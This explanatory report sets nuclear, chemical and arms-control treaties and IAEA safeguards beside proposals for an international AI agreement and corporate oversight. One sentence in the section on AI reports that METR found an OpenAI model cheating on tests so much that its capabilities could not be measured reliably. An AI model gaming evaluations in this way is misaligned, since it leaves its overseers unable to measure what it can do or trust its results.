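# International treaties and corporate governance for AI: lessons from nuclear, biological and digital-technology agreements

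## What does an agreement on a dangerous technology consist of?

An international agreement on a dangerous technology is a promise between states to limit what they build, keep, sell or use. Governments have made such promises about nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, about missiles and, more recently, about surveillance software and other digital tools. Many of these technologies are dual-use, meaning that they have both peaceful and harmful uses. Nuclear fission, for example, is used in both power plants and bombs. Governments and researchers are now considering an agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) too. Because private companies build most advanced AI, another question is how far corporate governance (the rules on who controls a company, whom its directors answer to and who checks them) could replace or supplement a treaty.

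### Treaties, declarations and pledges

The promises differ in legal weight. The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, agreed by states in 1969 and printed by the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office in 1980, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so an agreement's title does not determine whether it is a treaty. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, that depends on whether the parties meant to create legal rights and duties. Diplomats often use the word "declaration" to signal that they did not, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a treaty.

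A political declaration states shared aims and creates no legal duty. The Bletchley (2023) and Seoul (2024) declarations on AI are examples. A non-binding agreement can still be detailed. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Iran nuclear deal of 2015 contained detailed inspection duties, and that its negotiators made it a political agreement so that it would not need ratification by the US Senate.

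A company's voluntary pledge is weaker still. The Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states, and a treaty normally applies to companies through national law. Until a legislature passes that law, a pledge depends mostly on the company's will and its concern for its reputation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite an assessment in which companies' average compliance with their voluntary AI commitments to the White House was 53%.

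A treaty becomes binding in stages. Negotiators settle the text, and governments sign it. For most important treaties, signing does not yet bind a state to the terms, but the state must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose until it makes clear that it will not join. A state formally consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, and the interval between signature and ratification gives its government time to win approval at home and pass the necessary laws. A state that never signed can usually accede later, which has the same legal effect as ratification. The duties begin when the treaty enters into force, typically once a fixed number of states have ratified it, and they bind only the states that have consented.

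Many governments sign treaties without ratifying them. The US Senate, which must approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, rejected the ban on all nuclear tests in 1999. In 2019 President Trump announced that the United States would withdraw from the Arms Trade Treaty, which it had signed but never ratified. Andersson Sundén and colleagues looked for treaty features that predict the gap between signing and ratification. They found no statistically significant relationship between the gap and the number of verification mechanisms, the presence of dispute procedures, or whether the treaty was bilateral or multilateral. They suspect that domestic politics explains it, but they base this on individual cases and earlier literature, not their own data. A null result on a rough proxy can't rule out an effect, but it doesn't support the common worry that strict inspections deter states from ratifying.

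### The six working parts

Suppose twelve countries own powerful industrial lasers that cut ship steel but could blind satellites if fitted with different optics. The countries agree that each will operate no more than fifty lasers above one megawatt.

That ceiling is the rule. The negotiators chose a number and a power level because an inspector can count machines and measure their output. Under a ban on "lasers that threaten satellites", the inspector would have to guess at intentions. Real negotiators reasoned similarly in START I, the 1991 US–Soviet treaty, which capped each side's strategic warheads at 6,000 and included a long protocol on how to count them.

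Next, each country submits a declaration listing the site, owner and power of each of its large lasers. A large laser at an unlisted site is then a breach, and nobody has to prove what its owner meant to do with it. If the countries exchanged lists voluntarily and nobody checked them, diplomats would call the exchange a confidence-building measure.

Verification is the collection and judging of evidence on whether a party keeps the agreement. Some of this evidence can be collected remotely. For example, a satellite can photograph the heavy power lines and cooling equipment that a megawatt laser needs. Diplomats call a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote monitoring its national technical means, and the United States and the Soviet Union verified their 1972 agreements on missile launchers and missile defences by these means alone. The parties need inspectors to check what a satellite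 cannot see. Inspectors make regular visits to declared sites, and an agreement may also allow challenge inspections, which are visits at short notice to a site that one party suspects in another. Inspection can be extensive. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 and watched every truck that left the gate. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

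The parties' ability to check compliance also limits what they can agree to. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026) recount in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* that the United States and the Soviet Union first discussed a ban on all nuclear tests but could not agree on the number of on-site inspections. Their 1963 treaty therefore banned only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which each side could watch for with its own sensors, and underground testing continued.

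Suppose inspectors count fifty-three lasers in one country, and its government replies that three of them have no power supply. Somebody has to decide whether those three count. This judgement of compliance is separate from gathering the evidence. Treaties between two states usually assign it to a joint commission, and larger treaties often assign it to a council of member states. The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR (2019), found that the US–Soviet and later US–Russian commissions settled many technical disputes, but that success on the serious ones often depended on whether both sides still wanted the treaty. The INF Treaty's commission could not resolve each side's accusations against the other, and the treaty collapsed in 2019. Mayhew and colleagues conclude from this that parties should raise doubts early and, where possible, in private, because a public accusation tends to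 become a fixed position.

Enforcement is what the other parties do once they conclude that one of them has broken the agreement. The eleven remaining countries could stop selling it laser parts, impose trade sanctions, or leave and build more lasers of their own. They have no court that can enforce its rulings and, as the Council on Foreign Relations notes, no global police force. Even the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civil nuclear sites, cannot punish anyone. It reports to the UN Security Council, and if the Security Council votes for sanctions, each member state has to carry them out at home, as *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains.

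The last part is amendment. If engineers learn five years on to combine ten small lasers into one beam, every country can obey the rule by keeping each machine below a megawatt, and the satellites will be no safer than before. Changing a treaty takes the consent of all the parties unless it lays down another procedure, so any one of the twelve can block the change. A framework convention can make revision easier by setting principles and institutions and leaving detailed duties to later protocols. For the ozone layer, governments adopted a general convention in 1985 and set specific obligations in the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

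### Dual use, and why states accept limits

The twelve countries cannot ban large lasers outright, because their shipyards need them. Dual use complicates every part of an agreement, because the rule has to leave room for honest users and the inspectors have to tell them from the others. Andersson Sundén and colleagues contrast sarin, a nerve agent with no civilian use, with a cluster of AI chips, which can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. An inspector can check whether sarin is present, but with the chips somebody has to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is much easier to dispute. Some ingredients of nerve agents also have ordinary industrial uses, so the difference is one of degree.

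States that agree to limit themselves often do so because the agreement also binds a rival. Each of two rivals might prefer to be the only one with a weapon, but if each expects the other to match it, they can only choose between both having the weapon and neither having it. Going without it is cheaper and probably safer for both. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* treats arms control as a form of military cooperation between potential enemies to make war less likely and less destructive, and to spend less on preparing for it. Monitoring also gives each side early warning if the other starts to cheat.

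States also make agreements because they fear that a dangerous technology will spread. A state that has the technology wants few others to get it, and a state without it may willingly forgo it if its neighbours do the same. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which opened for signature in 1968, reflects both interests. They have not been enough to bring in every state, however. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan are outside the treaty, and all are believed to have nuclear weapons.

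Some states join an agreement mainly for the benefits. Wasil and colleagues list benefit-sharing among the common features of the agreements they compared. The IAEA helps its members with peaceful nuclear energy, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) helps its members with peaceful chemistry. This help may be the most tangible benefit of joining for a country that never planned to build the weapon.

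### How common is inspection?

Few agreements have the full set of parts. The broadest count comes from the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University in Sweden. The Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements* describes a database of arms control agreements since 1817, which a working group led by the conflict researcher Magnus Öberg released in June 2024 and extended in June 2025. The group coded the contents of each agreement using a common code book. Separate datasets cover the agreements, the weapons and facilities they regulate, the links between agreements, and "verified compliance mechanisms", the provisions for checking what a state has done. In April 2026, about sixty arms control professionals, researchers and students spent two days analysing the data for lessons on AI. Their analyses were quick and their write-ups are short, so the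 broad proportions are more reliable than the exact figures.

In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. At the highest level, someone other than the reporting state verifies compliance. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, states can only consult one another about their concerns. Nearly 40% of the agreements are at the lowest level, which has no oversight. This percentage counts agreements rather than weapons, so a minor nineteenth-century accord carries as much weight as the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

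Andersson Sundén and colleagues count 99 verified compliance mechanisms in 33 treaties, dating from 1959 to 2015. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, find the same 99 mechanisms in 31 agreements. Either way, roughly a quarter of the 128 agreements have at least one such mechanism. Who does the checking depends heavily on the number of parties. In agreements between two states, the parties inspect each other under 58 of the 61 mechanisms. In agreements among many states, that share falls to 53%, and international bodies run the other mechanisms. International bodies also carry out nine of the thirteen challenge verifications in the data, although they run only 21% of all mechanisms. Thirteen cases is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because an accusation from a neutral inspectorate is harder to dismiss than one from a rival.

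New agreements with verification have become rare. Wan and colleagues count seventeen in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, New START, was the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, and it expired in February 2026 without a successor. Wan and colleagues attribute the decline to the end of a period when rivals felt both vulnerable and trusting enough to allow inspections. They may be right, but counting only new agreements exaggerates the decline, because older ones still operate. The IAEA still carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities, and the OPCW still has around a hundred inspectors.

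Agreements differ as much in how strongly they check compliance as in whether they check it at all. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on six variables, giving the most weight to the number of mechanisms and the depth of access. START I scored highest, at 58.7. Treaties on high-risk weapons averaged about 14 points more than those on low-risk ones, with large exceptions. The paper attributes these exceptions to the politics of each negotiation, but this is an interpretation, since it did not measure politics. A legally binding agreement does not always have stronger checks than a political one. The Iran deal, a political agreement, scored 48.8, while the Biological Weapons Convention, a binding treaty, scored 18.8. Small differences in score mean little. The Antarctic Treaty scored slightly below the Biological Weapons Convention, even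 though it gives its leading parties a right to inspect one another's stations and the Convention has no inspectors.

*Who watches the watchers*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum that draws on the same 128 agreements, observes that coding can establish whether a mechanism exists but not who is subject to it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty looks almost mild when judged by its coded mechanisms, but in practice it puts the burden of inspection on states without nuclear weapons and does not subject the great powers' arsenals to the same scrutiny. Coded provisions also reveal little about how well inspectors did their work, and looking only at concluded agreements leaves out the negotiations that failed.

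### What an AI agreement would have to count

An AI model is a computer program that learns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. A frontier model is among the most capable of its time. Developers train a model by adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. The weights hold what the model has learned, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model.

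Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, which perform many calculations in parallel. Developers house them in data centres, large buildings with high-capacity power and cooling. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). If it runs continuously, a chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second performs about 8.6 × 10²¹ in a hundred days, and 10,000 such chips perform about 8.6 × 10²⁵. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies, much like the megawatt in the laser agreement.

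An inspector could count chips and buildings, but a model's weights are a file that fits on a few disks. This is one reason *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) concentrates on AI development that relies on thousands of chips.

The case for an agreement became more urgent in 2026, partly because outsiders struggled to measure the newest models. In June, the independent evaluator METR reported that one OpenAI model cheated on tests so much that METR could not reliably measure its capabilities (cited in Alva Myrdal Centre, 2026). The centre also warns that Europe gets its strongest cyber capability from a private company, under a licence that a foreign government can revoke, and that such access gives a country no say in how others train and oversee the models.

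## How was nuclear technology brought under international agreement?

In November 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. That month its president and the prime ministers of Britain and Canada declared that no single nation could keep a monopoly on them, and called for international control. The United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 to work out how this control would operate. The American government needed a proposal, and five consultants, among them the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, wrote one in about seven weeks.

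### International ownership

The consultants started with the idea most people had at the time, a ban on atomic weapons enforced by inspectors, but gave it up. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, explained why. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and much of the industry that produces fuel for power stations can also produce these. If nations ran the plants themselves, inspectors would have to establish that nobody was diverting any material, and the consultants cited an estimate that a single enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. The inspectors would also have to know as much as the operators, because they could not look for a factory if they had never heard of the principle it worked on, and few first-rate scientists would want the job. The consultants' most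 serious objection was political. Each nation would suspect its rivals of preparing in secret, which would give it a reason to do the same.

The Acheson-Lilienthal Report proposed an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every plant that could contribute to a bomb. Nations could still do research and generate power under its licence. Inspection would become much easier, because an enrichment plant run by anyone else would be a violation. Control was also easier because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The Authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that no country would gain a large advantage if the scheme collapsed and governments seized them.

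The plan had two weak points. The consultants hoped that producers could "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. Other scientists criticised the idea almost at once, and it never worked as hoped. The consultants also set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

### The Baruch Plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal at the United Nations. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the episode for lessons about AI and similar technologies. They found that Truman picked Baruch largely because Congress would accept him, and that Baruch rewrote the plan partly because he did not want to be a "messenger boy" for other people's work. Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private industry and added penalties for violations.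 In his speech of 14 June 1946, reprinted by Atomic Archive as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he asked for swift and certain penalties, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones once the system of control was working.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months, then arrange for control. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the veto would stay. At the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), Gromyko argued that the American plan put off the ban indefinitely while the United States went on making bombs and using them to pressure other countries. He said that removing the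 veto would violate the UN Charter and assume that the great powers were the likely cheats.

The two sides argued most about the veto, although it was probably the least important issue. American critics of Baruch's position pointed out that the only real sanction against a great power that broke the agreement would be the threat of war, which a Security Council veto could not prevent. The order of the steps was a much harder problem. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium supplies, including Soviet ones, while the United States still had its bombs. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union held only two cards, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the United States was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the United States could have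 withdrawn after the early stages and given up very little. Gromyko's proposed order had the reverse problem, because the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was building.

In December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report containing Baruch's proposals. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

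A better plan would probably have failed too. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which describes cables from Stalin's files, his foreign minister suggested adding international inspection to the Soviet proposal after the Americans had attacked the proposal for lacking it. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. Many American officials expected to stay ahead for years, and by mid-1946 the administration was negotiating mainly for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe also identify a problem that better diplomacy could not have solved, which is that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have revealed where to bomb the Soviet programme.

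They also draw a more hopeful lesson. A government with a monopoly on the world's most powerful weapon officially proposed giving it up, so a frightening enough technology can make radical ideas respectable for a while. But the support was shallow, and much of it disappeared once the proposal required real concessions. This is one case, and historians know far more about the American side than the Soviet side, so it is better evidence of how such talks can fail than of how likely they are to.

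### Atoms for Peace and the IAEA

The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952, the year the General Assembly dissolved the Atomic Energy Commission. President Eisenhower made a much smaller offer in his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the General Assembly in December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium and other fissile material to a new agency, which would make it available for power, medicine and farming. This avoided the dispute over the order of steps, because no country would have to disarm first or admit inspectors to a weapons plant. Soviet diplomats objected that power reactors also produce plutonium, so spreading them would spread the means of making bombs. They were right, but the Soviet Union joined anyway. Governments approved the statute of the new agency, the IAEA, in 1956, and it began work in 1957.

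The statute gives the IAEA two tasks: to promote peaceful nuclear energy and to ensure, as far as it can, that nobody uses its help for military purposes. The second task led to safeguards, the agency's accounting and inspection measures for nuclear material. At first these covered only what the agency supplied or what governments asked it to watch, so a country could build an uninspected reactor beside an inspected one. If inspectors find a breach, the agency's board of member states can cut off assistance, ask for materials back, suspend the offender's membership rights and report the breach to the Security Council. Sanctions then depend largely on the great powers, as Wasil (2024) notes in *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?*.

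The IAEA never became the bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had described, because the United States and the Soviet Union preferred to supply friendly countries directly. India, for example, received a research reactor from Canada and heavy water for it from the United States. India promised to use them peacefully, but the IAEA did not inspect the reactor.

### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

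After France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, the Americans and the Soviets both wanted the spread to stop. They drafted most of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) together, and states without the bomb used the negotiations to get something in return. The treaty entered into force in 1970. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which means the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. Every other country can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Five articles contain most of the bargain:

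- **Article I:** The five nuclear-weapon states may not transfer nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone. They may not help a non-nuclear-weapon state to make them either.
- **Article II:** The non-nuclear-weapon states promise not to acquire or make nuclear weapons.
- **Article III:** The non-nuclear-weapon states must accept IAEA safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, including what they produce themselves. Parties may export nuclear material and specialised equipment to these states only under safeguards.
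- **Article IV:** All parties keep an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy, and those able to help others with it should do so.
- **Article VI:** All parties undertake to negotiate in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The article sets no deadline.

The negotiators of the Non-Proliferation Treaty chose roughly the system that Oppenheimer and the other consultants had rejected in the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report. Countries can own enrichment plants, and others rely on inspections and on their promise not to build weapons. Article II bans states without nuclear weapons from acquiring them but does not ban enrichment, so a state can lawfully build much of what it would need for a weapon. International ownership would have prevented this, but by the 1960s countries such as West Germany and Japan had nuclear industries, and they probably would not have handed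 these over while the five recognized nuclear powers kept their weapons.

### Control by sellers

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a Canadian-supplied reactor. India had not joined the NPT, so the test did not violate it, and the Indian government called the test a peaceful explosion. The main nuclear exporters concluded that they needed stricter conditions of sale. Seven of them began meeting in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They met outside the treaty's institutions partly because France had not joined the NPT.

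The Nuclear Suppliers Group sets guidelines that each member applies through its own export controls, the national licensing rules on selling sensitive goods abroad. The first guidelines, published in 1978, listed nuclear goods that members would sell only on certain conditions. The buyer's government had to promise not to use the goods for any nuclear explosive, accept IAEA safeguards on them, protect them from theft and get the seller's consent before passing on the most sensitive items. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling technology for enrichment and for reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel. They tightened the rules in 1992, after inspectors discovered that Iraq, a party to the NPT, had used imported industrial equipment in a secret nuclear weapons programme. They added a list of dual-use goods and required buyers to accept safeguards on all their nuclear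 material before major nuclear sales.

A major advantage of export controls is that supplier countries can refuse a sale without the buyer's agreement. But the controls work only while nearly all capable suppliers take part and can supervise their own companies. A network around the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan bought parts for enrichment centrifuges from firms in several countries, and later supplied the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. In 2008, at the urging of the United States, the Nuclear Suppliers Group also bent its own rules by exempting India from the requirement for safeguards on all its nuclear material. Many developing countries see the group as a cartel that restricts their rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

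### How much did the treaty achieve?

In March 1963 President Kennedy warned that fifteen or twenty states might have nuclear weapons by 1975. Today nine do, the five that the NPT recognises and four outside it. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The gap between today's nine nuclear-armed states and the twenty Kennedy warned of is a poor measure of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's effect. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests when he gave that figure, and a country that can build a bomb will not necessarily do so. Alliances account for a good part of the restraint. West Germany, Japan and South Korea had American protection, and in the 1970s Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop work that could have led to a bomb. Sweden had the scientists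 and the reactors, but it gave up its weapons plans in the 1960s, partly because the money would have come out of its conventional forces. Governments that did not want the bomb gave up little by signing, while India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out, so comparing members with non-members would exaggerate the treaty's effect.

The NPT still probably did something that alliances and cost could not. IAEA inspections give Japan's neighbours some evidence that it is not building a bomb, whereas an American guarantee only reassures Japan about its own enemies. The treaty also forces members that want a bomb to work in secret, which is slower and riskier, and it has helped to make acquiring one seem illegitimate. *No Consensus, Again* (Bandarra, 2026) credits the NPT with a central role in preventing proliferation. That seems right if it means that the treaty made it safer for countries with little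 need of a bomb to go without one. It did much less to stop governments that badly wanted one. The consultants of 1946 were therefore too pessimistic about inspection in general, but their worries fit hard cases such as Iraq quite well.

### Unequal duties and the 2026 Review Conference

The NPT lets five countries keep nuclear weapons for an unspecified time but forbids them to all other members. India has refused to join largely on this ground. The treaty also requires inspections only in the other member countries, although the five have accepted some voluntarily. The nuclear powers have made some progress on disarmament, and the world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000. But the United States and Russia made most of those cuts, and no treaty now limits their arsenals. The NPT originally ran for 25 years, and non-nuclear-weapon states lost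 leverage when the parties extended it indefinitely in 1995.

The parties meet about every five years to review the treaty, and they adopt a final document only by consensus. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press's *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026), and failed in 2015 and 2022. The conference of April and May 2026 also failed, after four weeks of talks in New York. Its president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, produced four drafts but did not put the last one forward for adoption. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the passages cut from the text by then included calls for a successor to New START and for no first use of nuclear weapons, criticism of states expanding their arsenals, and a reference to keeping nuclear weapons under human control.

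Even this weaker draft failed, over a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. The United States said it had been ready to accept the draft and that Iran had held the other parties hostage. Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked in February, accused them of misusing the conference and called the Western nuclear powers' refusal to disarm a manifest violation of their obligations. Outside observers spread the blame more widely. The Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026) points to American insistence on mentioning Iran and to the intransigence of the five nuclear-weapon states. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) cites the Iran war and the five powers' resistance to serious talks on disarmament.

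The failure did not change the legal duties of the treaty's 191 parties. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament affairs, told reporters after the conference that the nuclear-weapon states were wrong to assume that others would keep their side of the bargain regardless of progress under Article VI. The next review is due in 2031.

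## How do inspectors check nuclear commitments?

Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty leaves the details of IAEA safeguards to a separate agreement between the agency and each state without nuclear weapons. In the early 1970s the IAEA negotiated a single template for these "comprehensive safeguards agreements". Under them, a state submits accounts of its nuclear material, and inspectors work mostly like auditors, checking whether the accounts are true.

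### Declarations and material accounting

The state first declares every site that holds nuclear material, apart from uranium mines, mills and some waste stores. It also sends the IAEA the design of each plant. Inspectors compare the design with the building during construction and afterwards, because a hidden room or pipe would make cheating much easier. The design also helps them decide where to measure.

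The government then has to make each operator keep accounts. The IAEA divides a plant into areas and treats each one rather like a bank account. The operator measures the stock at the start of a period, records what enters and leaves, and measures the stock again at the end. The discrepancy is the "material unaccounted for":

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

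If an area starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg and ships 280 kg, it should hold 520 kg. If the operator finds 517 kg, 3 kg is unaccounted for.

Inspectors compare the amount of nuclear material in a plant's records with the amount found there. At a power reactor the difference should be zero, because the fuel comes in numbered assemblies that an inspector can count. A reprocessing plant dissolves used fuel and handles plutonium as a liquid or powder. Every instrument has some error and a little material sticks to the pipes, so the plant's accounts almost never balance exactly, and a few missing kilograms may not mean that anyone has taken plutonium.

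Baker points out that declarations are useful even when a state cheats, because a state that must report amounts and places has to tell much more detailed lies, which are easier to disprove. While the IAEA was investigating a suspected reactor in Syria that Israel had bombed, Syria explained that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration.

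### How much missing material matters?

The IAEA needs to know how large a loss of nuclear material it must detect, and how quickly. It measures the amount against a "significant quantity", which its safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive cannot be excluded. A significant quantity is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. These figures allow for losses during manufacture. Some critics think they are far too high and that a capable state could make a bomb with between an eighth and a half as much.

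The timeliness goal is the period within which inspectors should be able to detect a diversion, the removal of material from peaceful use. To set this goal, the agency estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into metal bomb parts, assuming the state had already built and tested everything else.

| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
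| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Unused highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days from metal, 1–3 weeks from compounds | 1 month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 12 months |

A one-month goal is longer than some of the conversion times it is meant to match. Critics also say that a one-year goal is too long for low-enriched uranium, because modern centrifuges can enrich it much faster than was possible when the agency set the goal.

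Accounting alone cannot meet these goals at a large plant. Suppose a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the operator can measure this flow to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. An 8 kg shortfall in the accounts at the end of the year could easily be measurement error.

Detecting a theft is harder than the 80 kg uncertainty in the plant's accounts suggests. If 80 kg is one standard deviation, an honest plant's accounts come within 80 kg of balancing in about two years out of three. Inspectors who tolerate a false alarm one year in twenty must set the alarm at a shortfall of about 130 kg. Stealing 8 kg, or one significant quantity, would then raise the chance of an alarm from 5% to only about 6%. A thief would have to take around 260 kg, or 33 significant quantities, before the inspectors had a 95% chance of noticing. Instruments ten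 times as accurate would still leave an uncertainty of 8 kg.

Closing the accounts every month helps detect a sudden theft. The plant handles about 670 kg in a month, so the uncertainty falls to about 7 kg, and the loss of several bombs' worth would stand out. But someone who took 700 grams a month would have a significant quantity within a year, and each month's loss would be well within the error. The monthly errors may not cancel out over the year, because a badly calibrated instrument tends to err in the same direction every time. The IAEA's glossary calls hiding a theft within the measurement error "diversion into MUF" (material unaccounted for).

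### Seals, cameras and random checks

The agency fills the gap with evidence that nobody removed the material. Inspectors measure a container once and close it with a seal that is hard to open or copy without leaving a trace. On later visits they only need to check the seal. Cameras watch storage areas, including those too radioactive for people to enter. If the seal is intact and the recordings show no movement, the old measurement still holds, and the agency has kept what it calls "continuity of knowledge". At the 8,000 kg plant, cameras and radiation detectors on the exits could provide good evidence that no plutonium had left, even though the accounts could not. Inspectors also have to protect the equipment, for example by sealing the cameras and testing the detectors on samples of known strength.

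Random sampling reduces how much inspectors have to measure. The IAEA aims for a detection probability of at least 90% for the most sensitive material. In a store of 1,000 cans, each containing 2 kg of plutonium, a thief could get 8 kg by emptying four cans. Inspectors would have to check about 440 cans at random to have a 90% chance of picking at least one of the four, but a quick weighing would reveal an empty can. The thief could instead take 40 grams from each of 200 cans. A rough check would miss a loss that small, but one can in five would now be short, so inspectors would need to measure only eleven precisely. They therefore check many cans roughly and a few very carefully.

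Inspectors normally give at least 24 hours' notice, but the agency also makes randomly timed visits and inspects some enrichment plants unannounced. Some operators must report each delivery when it arrives and keep it on site for a fixed time, so that an inspector arriving at random can compare the report with the material. Officials of the host state may accompany inspectors but may not interfere with their work.

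If inspectors find a discrepancy, the IAEA first asks the state to explain it. The agency can measure again, sometimes with part of the plant shut down, or request a special inspection that goes beyond its usual access.

### The conclusion about a state

Each year the IAEA uses this evidence to draw a conclusion about each state. If a state has only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the agency concludes at most that the declared material remained in peaceful use. In 2024, the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and drew conclusions for 175 of them. The other fifteen had an outdated protocol for states with little nuclear material, which restricts inspections too much to support a conclusion.

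The agency can report a state to the Security Council if it cannot verify that the state is complying, even without proof that the state diverted nuclear material. In practice, according to Baker, it seems to reserve such reports for serious violations with fairly clear evidence.

Iran shows how quickly inspectors' knowledge becomes outdated when they cannot return. The IAEA stopped its inspections there in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States attacked several Iranian nuclear sites, and by the end of the month it had decided to withdraw its inspectors. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60% just before the attacks. This would contain up to about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The agency aims to detect the loss of a single significant quantity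 within a month, but five months after the attacks its inspectors had not been able to verify the material. The director general told the agency's board in June 2026 that all field verification in Iran had stopped in February. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) noted that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about material previously declared at several Iranian facilities.

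### Iraq's undeclared programme

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. After a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, the Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers there. They discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in buildings next to the ones they had been visiting. One of its methods was to enrich uranium with huge electromagnets, a technique the United States had used for its first bomb and later abandoned as inefficient.

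The earlier inspectors had mostly done what their agreement required. They had checked the correctness of Iraq's declaration, meaning whether the material it listed was where Iraq said it was, but had not established its completeness, meaning whether Iraq had listed everything. Inspectors can test correctness by measuring what is on the list. Testing completeness requires searching for anything not on the list, potentially anywhere in the country, and even a search that finds nothing can't fully prove that the list is complete.

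The negotiators of the 1970s had reasons for leaving this gap. According to the experts Baker cites, they expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants, and they thought few countries could build a complete set of nuclear plants on their own. They also considered far-reaching access politically unacceptable and knew of no good method for finding hidden sites. The first assumption proved wrong in Iraq. The others were more reasonable at the time but became outdated, and the agreements had no easy procedure for revision.

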